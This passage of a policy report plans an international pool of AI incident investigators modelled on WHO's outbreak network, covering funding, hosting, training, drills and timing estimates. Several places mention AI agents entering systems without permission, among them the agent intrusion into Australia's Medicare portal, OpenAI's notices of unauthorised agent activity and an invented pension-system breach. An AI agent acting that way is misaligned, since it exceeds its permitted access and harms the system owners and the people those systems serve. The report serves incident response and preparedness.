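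Developers could reasonably pay towards the fund, since their products create the need for it. But a company shouldn't pay directly for the investigation of its own incident, because it may then expect a say in how long the work lasts. An annual fee that doesn't depend on incidents would avoid this. If governments can agree to it, they should set the fee by law, because a company could stop paying a voluntary fee after an unwelcome report.

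The fund should also pay for replacements at the small institutes, because an institute with fifteen staff loses nearly 7 per cent of its workforce when it lends one evaluator.

### How the United States left

CDC says it had supplied 842 deployments to 61 GOARN responses by late 2022, more than any organisation except WHO. It put GOARN's total at 3,500 deployments and 160 missions. If both counts use the same definitions, CDC had supplied about 24% of the deployments and taken part in about 38% of the missions.

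Ray Arthur, a CDC epidemiologist on loan to WHO, led the response in Gulu in 2000 and later sat on the Steering Committee. CDC also watched for signs of new outbreaks, helped develop training for response teams, and assigned several people to Go.Data, the software that GOARN partners use to record cases and contacts. Replacing people who have taught others and run the tools for twenty years takes much longer than finding an epidemiologist from another country to fill one place on a mission.

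On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO. When it joined in 1948, the country had reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. The notice period did little to protect cooperation, because CDC's instruction to stop working with WHO came on 26 January and took effect at once. When the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, the United States still owed about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025.

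An early test came when Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak on 30 January 2025, four days after the instruction. GOARN was still able to help, but one outbreak in an experienced country is little evidence of how it would cope without CDC in another epidemic like West Africa's. Salmon and Effler's count of deployments stops at the end of 2024, three weeks before the order, so it can't show what has changed since.

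The loss of American money affected WHO more widely. Its member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. In November 2025 WHO said its workforce would shrink by nearly a quarter by the middle of 2026. These totals don't show what happened to GOARN's support team, but a proportional cut would remove three of its twelve people.

GOARN still listed more than 310 partners in May 2026, though the list may be out of date and being on it isn't an offer of help. The network benefited from having institutions rather than states as members, because an American university doesn't have to leave when its government does. California joined GOARN in its own right within days of the US withdrawal, and Illinois and New York City soon followed. They can't replace a national agency with laboratories and thousands of staff, but they keep American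 experts in touch with the network.

CDC also lost a way to join outbreak responses. Arthur had explained that GOARN let his agency take part even when the affected country had not asked CDC directly. CDC now needs its own invitation. A large member may hesitate to give up such advantages, but the January 2025 order came from the White House and not from CDC, which understood them.

### If a large member left an AI pool

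GOARN lost perhaps a quarter of the people it could draw on, and an AI pool could lose more. If the UK institute provided 12 of the 30 people on the roster, its departure would cut the number on call from five to three and might remove the only two forensic specialists. Limiting each member to a quarter of the roster, for example, would reduce the damage, as would requiring that people from at least two countries cover every essential skill. Both rules would mean turning down some good people from the largest institute, which would be hard to defend in a year when no member leaves.

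The American institute matters because most of the leading developers outside China are in the United States, and the US government can help or hinder their contact with foreign investigators. It blocked early access for the UK institute until October 2026, for example. If the American institute left an AI pool, the remaining members might still have plenty of evaluators but no models for them to evaluate. The number of experts a member lends is therefore a poor guide to how much its departure would hurt the pool.

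No contract can prevent a government from leaving, and the American example shows that a long notice period may protect very little. The pool can still agree on what happens to work in progress. An expert from the departing country should be allowed to finish her current mission, or at least hand over her notes. The pool should keep copies of the evidence it already holds. Agreements with developers should name the pool as a party, so that they don't lapse when the developer's home institute withdraws. Even then, a company would be unlikely to honour an agreement if its own government forbade it.

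California may be worth approaching early. State law already requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, and several leading developers have their headquarters there. California joined GOARN after the federal government left WHO. If it could also join the pool alongside the federal institute, the pool would keep some contact with the place where most of the evidence is if the institute later left. A hostile federal government might try to stop California from joining.

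### Five possible hosts

AI has no equivalent of WHO to host the pool. One of the institutes could run it, or they could take turns. They could also ask the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies), a UN body or a non-profit to run it.

| Host | Trust | Speed | Access to developers | Exposure to one government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One institute | good among members, weaker outside | fast | good, if it is the UK or US institute | very high |
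| Rotating secretariat | good | slow after each handover | changes with the host | high, but for a limited time |
| OECD | good among its own members | slow for anything that needs consensus | limited | moderate |
| UN body | widest, but some will fear for their secrets | slow | poor | moderate |
| Non-profit | depends on its funding and record | fast | good for a few | depends on where it is registered |

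If one institute ran the pool, the UK institute would have the strongest claim, since it already coordinates the network and has the most staff. It could probably open a duty desk within weeks. But a government can change its institute's purpose. In February 2025, a British minister replaced "safety" in the institute's name with "security" and narrowed its work. A country in dispute with Britain might also hesitate to send British officials a list of security flaws in its hospital computers.

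A rotating secretariat would spread the influence and the cost among members. With ten members and one-year terms, however, each institute would run the pool only once a decade and would lose its experience between turns. An institute with fifteen staff would have to give up a fifth of them to supply three coordinators. If an incident occurred in the week of a handover, the coordinators handling it would be new to the job. It makes more sense to rotate the committee chair and keep the same coordinators.

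**The OECD** already tracks AI incidents reported in the press and has published a common framework for reporting them. It has a legal identity and can hold money for many governments. However, Kenya and Singapore are not members, and the OECD normally decides by consensus, so a single member can hold up a decision. It also has no experience examining a model after an attack. Its staff would be better at managing the fund and the paperwork than at running a mission.

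**A UN body** would be the natural choice for countries outside the network, including China, and it comes closest to WHO's position. But the broad membership that makes it acceptable to them would make developers reluctant to hand over logs. Getting a mandate would take years, and US support is doubtful, since in January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, about half of them UN bodies. A UN host would be a poor choice for a pool starting with ten members, though it may suit a later one with sixty.

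A non-profit could run the pool. FIRST, a non-profit association founded in 1990, links hundreds of computer security incident response teams from governments, companies and universities. It has shown that such teams will share sensitive information through a body that no state runs. A non-profit does not take orders from ministers, but it is still subject to the law of the country where it is registered. FIRST is registered in the United States, and in 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export rules.

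The pool also needs funding. If developers provide it, affected countries may distrust the pool's findings. If a single government does, the pool will have the same problem it was meant to avoid. METR's agreements suggest that a well-regarded non-profit can get more access to a developer than most institutes can, which is a good reason to include such non-profits as members, whoever the host is.

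### A host that others can replace

The UK institute seems to be the best host for now, on conditions that make it replaceable. GOARN never needed a plan for a second host, because no other organisation could do what WHO does, but several institutes could run a roster of 30 people.

At least one of the three coordinators should come from a member other than the host and stay for at least two years. The committee's chair should not be British while Britain is the host. The OECD, or another body outside the host's control, should hold the emergency fund so that a new government in London can't freeze it. The host's term could last three years and be renewed by a vote of the other members.

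The Singapore and Ottawa desks could then also take turns running the whole pool, each for one month a year, handling alerts, contracts and payments without London's help. If Singapore couldn't pay for an expert's ticket without calling London, the members would find out in a quiet month. This arrangement would also settle who takes charge when the host country itself has the incident. If an AI agent got into British hospital computers, for example, Ottawa would circulate Britain's request for help.

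## Testing the pool: an AI incident taken through each step

Taking monthly turns in charge would show whether Singapore and Ottawa can run an AI pool without London, but not whether employers would release their experts or whether a developer would give those experts any access. Health agencies look for such weaknesses by putting responders through simulated outbreaks, holding exercises with whole governments, and timing responses to real outbreaks. Governments have started to hold exercises for AI crises too, but the published accounts mostly concern decisions by senior officials, and none describes a country trying to borrow an evaluator.

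### GOARN's outbreak course

GOARN began training people in 2005 with classroom lectures and switched to a simulation in 2011. Christensen, Fisher and colleagues (2021) describe the simulation in *Training for outbreak response through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*. Participants join an international team in a fictional South-East Asian country where a disease of unknown cause is spreading. Three teams, each with a mix of specialists, have to divide up the work, set priorities and submit reports while politicians and residents press them for answers. The simulation covers the first six weeks of the outbreak. Since 2016 the course has lasted five days, about four-fifths of it in the simulation, and the organisers have used costumes, real hospitals and real WHO offices.

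The organisers expect participants to know their own subject already. The course lets them practise skills they may never have needed at home, such as agreeing with strangers from other fields on what to do first.

Between 2016 and 2019 GOARN received over 900 applications for 144 places on six courses. Applicants had to send a letter from their institution supporting a future deployment, and the selectors considered how likely each person was to go. GOARN also linked its training records to its deployment platform, so whoever compares offers can see which courses a candidate has completed. But in 2021 GOARN was still looking for a way to compare training with later deployments. Christensen and colleagues, several of whom worked for WHO, therefore couldn't show that the training had made anyone more likely to go or more useful on arrival.

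Only 17 of the 47 partners that Parry and colleagues surveyed in 2022 had staff or members who had taken part in training at any level, although most had joined partly for the training.

GOARN's courses took 24 people at a time on average, so two courses would cover an AI roster of 30. Participants could spend the week in an imaginary ministry with practice logs, an official in charge who knows little about AI, and an engineer from the developer who answers only exactly what she is asked. Several institutes would have to teach the AI course together. GOARN has considered letting partners run its course on their own, but no single institution has specialists in every field it covers.

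### Exercise Polaris

The Global Health Emergency Corps, which WHO launched in 2023, is a framework rather than a standing team. It sets out how countries should organise their own emergency workers and connect them with those of other countries and with networks such as GOARN. WHO first tested it in April 2025 in Exercise Polaris, a two-day simulation in which more than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies and other organisations responded to a fictional virus (WHO, 2025).

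The second, larger exercise took place on 22 and 23 April 2026. According to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026), more than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas responded to an imaginary outbreak that had reached 27 countries. Malaysia's team had to manage simulated shortages of clinical and laboratory staff. During the exercise, the organisers used a survey of partner organisations' capacities to match countries' needs with people who might be free. GOARN had no such map of capacities in 2022, so this was a useful test of whether one would help.

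WHO hasn't reported how many of the needs it could match. The published results mostly cover participants' opinions and what they did next. Brunei, for example, later reviewed its monitoring of travellers with neighbouring countries. In PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity*, an official from Paraguay said the region needed better early warnings to the public. WHO's news release after the 2025 exercise quoted Mike Ryan as calling it a strong signal that "we are collectively more ready than we were", but he ran the programme that had organised the exercise.

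An exercise announced in advance also can't show whether anyone would answer the phone on a Sunday night, or whether a laboratory would actually release its virologist. An AI pool should therefore run some tests without warning, even if they are much smaller.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

Real outbreaks are a stricter test. In 2021 Tom Frieden, the former CDC director, and four colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection, and complete the first response actions within seven days of notification. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that WHO has since added the target to its programme of work.

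The main study of the target is by Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*. Officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda went back through the records of 41 health events from 2018 to 2022 and reconstructed the dates. They counted an event as detected when anybody first recorded it. The response period ended when they had completed the last of seven actions:

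- starting an investigation
- assessing the risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- treating patients and controlling infection in health facilities
- taking protective measures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up coordination

Only 11 of the 41 events (27 per cent) met all three parts of the target. The table compares the study with Uganda's response to an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the most common Ebola virus, and with the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

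| Period | Target | Median of 41 events | Events that met the target | Uganda, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence to detection | 7 days | 6 days | 54% | 6 days | about 55 days |
| Detection to notification | 1 day | 0 days | 71% | under 1 day | 29 days |
| Notification to completing the first actions | 7 days | 8 days | 49% | 2 days | at least 12 days |

Countries took the first action within a day of notification in 80 per cent of events, but completed all seven actions on time in fewer than half. They did best with haemorrhagic fevers, meeting the whole target in six of 11 events. They met it in none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, where completing the seven took a median of 31 days. Measuring only when the first person started work would have hidden these delays, and it would hide similar delays in an AI pool.

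The officials also reported that delays in detection occurred mostly in clinics, often because health workers didn't suspect the disease. The most common obstacle to the response was a lack of money or other resources they could use immediately. Bochner and colleagues cite an earlier study from Nigeria, where a fund for outbreak investigations cut the median time to respond from six days to two.

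These results are less reliable than their precision makes them look. Each country chose its own events and judged its own performance. When an action's date was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which could make a response look faster than it was. Three of the study's authors had helped propose the target. The researchers planned to study next whether meeting the target reduces illness and death.

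*Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uganda met all three parts in May 2026. The director general of health services named an incident commander within three hours of laboratory confirmation. Uganda already had an emergency operations centre, trained response teams and an 84-bed treatment unit. Even so, the first known patient spent three days in a private hospital, and the health authorities learned of the case from a community leader on the day the patient died.

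The six-day count starts when the first infected person crossed the border from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so it leaves out the time the virus had already been spreading there. The AI institutes would need to choose their own starting point before an incident. The day an agent first enters a system without permission seems best. Starting the count when somebody noticed would leave out the 55 days that the Medicare intrusion went unseen.

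### AI crisis exercises in 2025 and 2026

The AI exercises most similar to Polaris took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that each session had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, so the ministers could no longer control the attacks through one company.

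The officials spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold. They didn't know which public systems were most exposed, and they had only the developer's word for how dangerous its model was. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. The officials were also reluctant to restrain the developer, because that meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company. A small country might meet the same reluctance if it asks the developer's home government to help it obtain logs.

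RAND has run many other games of this type. Its report *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 of them, held between June 2025 and February 2026. Another report in the series, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), summarises four in which players advised the US president as a national security committee. Some players have relevant experience. Leo Varadkar, a former Irish prime minister, played the British prime minister in a simulated cyberattack in London, according to The Irish Times' *Leo Varadkar plays British prime minister in ‘fun and interesting’ cyberattack simulation* (2026).

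These games can reveal that a government lacks a threshold or a phone number, but not how long it takes to insure an evaluator or open a set of logs, because players can simply say it has been done. Two earlier American exercises were closer to the practical work. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says that companies, federal agencies and international participants looked for better ways to share information about AI security incidents, and that the agency would use the lessons in a playbook.

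Members of the AI institutes' network have practised evaluation together. The European Commission reports that in the network's third joint test, they examined how to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The network could turn its next joint test into a crisis exercise by giving the teams logs from a past incident, a deadline and a developer who is slow to reply.

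Real developers should take part. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that companies are privately rehearsing for AI disasters, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios. If one of these rehearsals included a request from a foreign government, both sides would learn who has to approve it.

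### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A country outside the AI institutes' network has its own institute with 20 staff. The staff discover that a foreign developer's AI agents have entered the system that pays the country's pensions. They know which developer, but not what the agents changed or whether any are still active. They need 12 specialists for six weeks, or 504 person-days.

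Suppose the pool consists of the network's 10 institutes plus 20 universities and non-profits. In the first version of the test, nobody has prepared anything, so the coordinator puts out an open call and everyone begins the paperwork afterwards. In the second, the pool has the roster of 30 people described earlier, and the agreements on lending, evidence and hosting are already in force. The durations come from real cases where possible, and the table marks the others as assumed.

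| Step | Open call | Roster and agreements | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government decides to ask for help | 3 days | 1 day | Équateur in 2018, from declaration to preliminary call; Uganda in 2026, from first alert to declaration |
| Experts are chosen and travel | 20 days | 3 days | the British team in 2018, at most; CDC in Lagos in 2014 |
| The developer gives access, in the meantime | 9 days | 1 day (assumed) | the Hugging Face case, from linking the attacks to the outsiders' first visit |
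| Accounts and briefing | 2 days (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) | none |
| First experts examine the evidence | day 25 | day 5 | the steps above |

Recruitment and the talks with the developer run at the same time. With an open call, the developer is ready on day 12, but the experts are not ready until day 23. Setting up accounts takes two more days, until day 25.

Finding enough people is a problem in both versions. In the survey of GOARN partners, 40 per cent called themselves ready to deploy. If the same share of the pool's 30 members could each send one person, the open call would produce exactly 12 people, with nobody in reserve, and the real number would probably be lower.

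The roster has only five people on call, so the other seven would have to come from the 25 who are off duty. If employers released 40 per cent of those as well, ten would be available. If this took an extra week, the seven would start on day 12. By the end of the sixth week after the discovery, the prepared pool would then have provided 395 person-days of work and the open call 204.

Both versions also assume that everyone stays for six weeks. If each expert could stay only 27 days, the median for GOARN's missions in the Western Pacific, the work would take 19 people. The prepared pool would have 15, though the next five would probably come on duty before the mission ended. The host would also struggle, because its staff of 20 would have to brief and supervise 12 visitors and then their replacements.

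### Which step causes the delay

With an open call and a willing developer, choosing experts and getting them there takes up most of the time. The 20-day estimate for this is uncertain because it comes from a single mission by a standing team, and an ordinary university might need longer. Even if the pool halved that time, the first experts would not start until day 15.

But the developer might not be willing. OpenAI had invited its investigators itself, and a company that feared prosecution would probably take longer than nine days to admit people sent by a foreign government. The next table shows when the first experts could examine the developer's evidence if we assume admission takes 30 days instead.

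| Prepared beforehand | Developer agrees in 9 days | Developer agrees in 30 days (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | day 25 | day 35 |
| Roster and lending agreement only | day 11 | day 32 |
| Evidence agreement only | day 25 | day 25 |
| Everything | day 5 | day 5 |

If the developer is slow, a roster without an evidence agreement saves only three days. The forensic specialists could still start on the pension system's own servers in the first week, but the evaluators would have no model to test. An evidence agreement on its own saves no time if the developer would have agreed quickly anyway. The institutes can set up a roster without anyone else's permission, so they may be tempted to do that and not pursue an evidence agreement.

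The last row assumes that the developer keeps to its agreement. If it doesn't, the second row applies and the country depends on the developer's home government.

### If half the members withdraw

Now suppose that half the pool's members keep their experts at home because they fear the same agents have entered their own systems. That could easily happen. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

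The open call would then produce six people. The roster would shrink to 15, of whom perhaps three would be on call. Employers might release five of the other 12, making eight in all.

| | Experts | Person-days in the first six weeks | Person-days in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call, all members | 12 | 204 | 504 |
| Roster and agreements, all members | 12 | 395 | 504 |
| Open call, half the members | 6 | 102 | 252 |
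| Roster and agreements, half the members | 8 | 261 | 336 |

In the first six weeks, half of a prepared pool would do more work than all of an unprepared one. That half would still leave a third of the job undone, and the country would have to hire forensic analysts or drop some of its questions.

A later withdrawal would do less harm to the prepared pool. If half the members recalled their people on day 20, the pool's 12 experts would already have done 131 person-days of work and could hand over their notes, while the experts from the open call would not have started.

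All these figures depend on a few real cases and several guesses, so an official shouldn't treat day 5 as a forecast. The pool could replace the guesses with its own measurements after two or three drills.

### How to tell whether a pool exists

An official who wants to know whether a pool exists in more than name could ask for six measurements:

1. The number of days from a request to the first expert examining evidence, and to the whole team doing so. Drills should count as well as real missions.
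2. How many of the five people on call answer an unannounced call within an hour, with their employers confirming their release the same day.
3. How many of the main developers have opened a set of practice logs to a visiting investigator within a day. A signed agreement that nobody has tried shouldn't count.
4. How many essential skills at least two countries can still supply after the organiser of a drill has removed half the members at random.
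5. The share of requests that the pool has filled, with the reasons for each refusal.
6. How many of the faults found in the last exercise the members have repaired and tested again.
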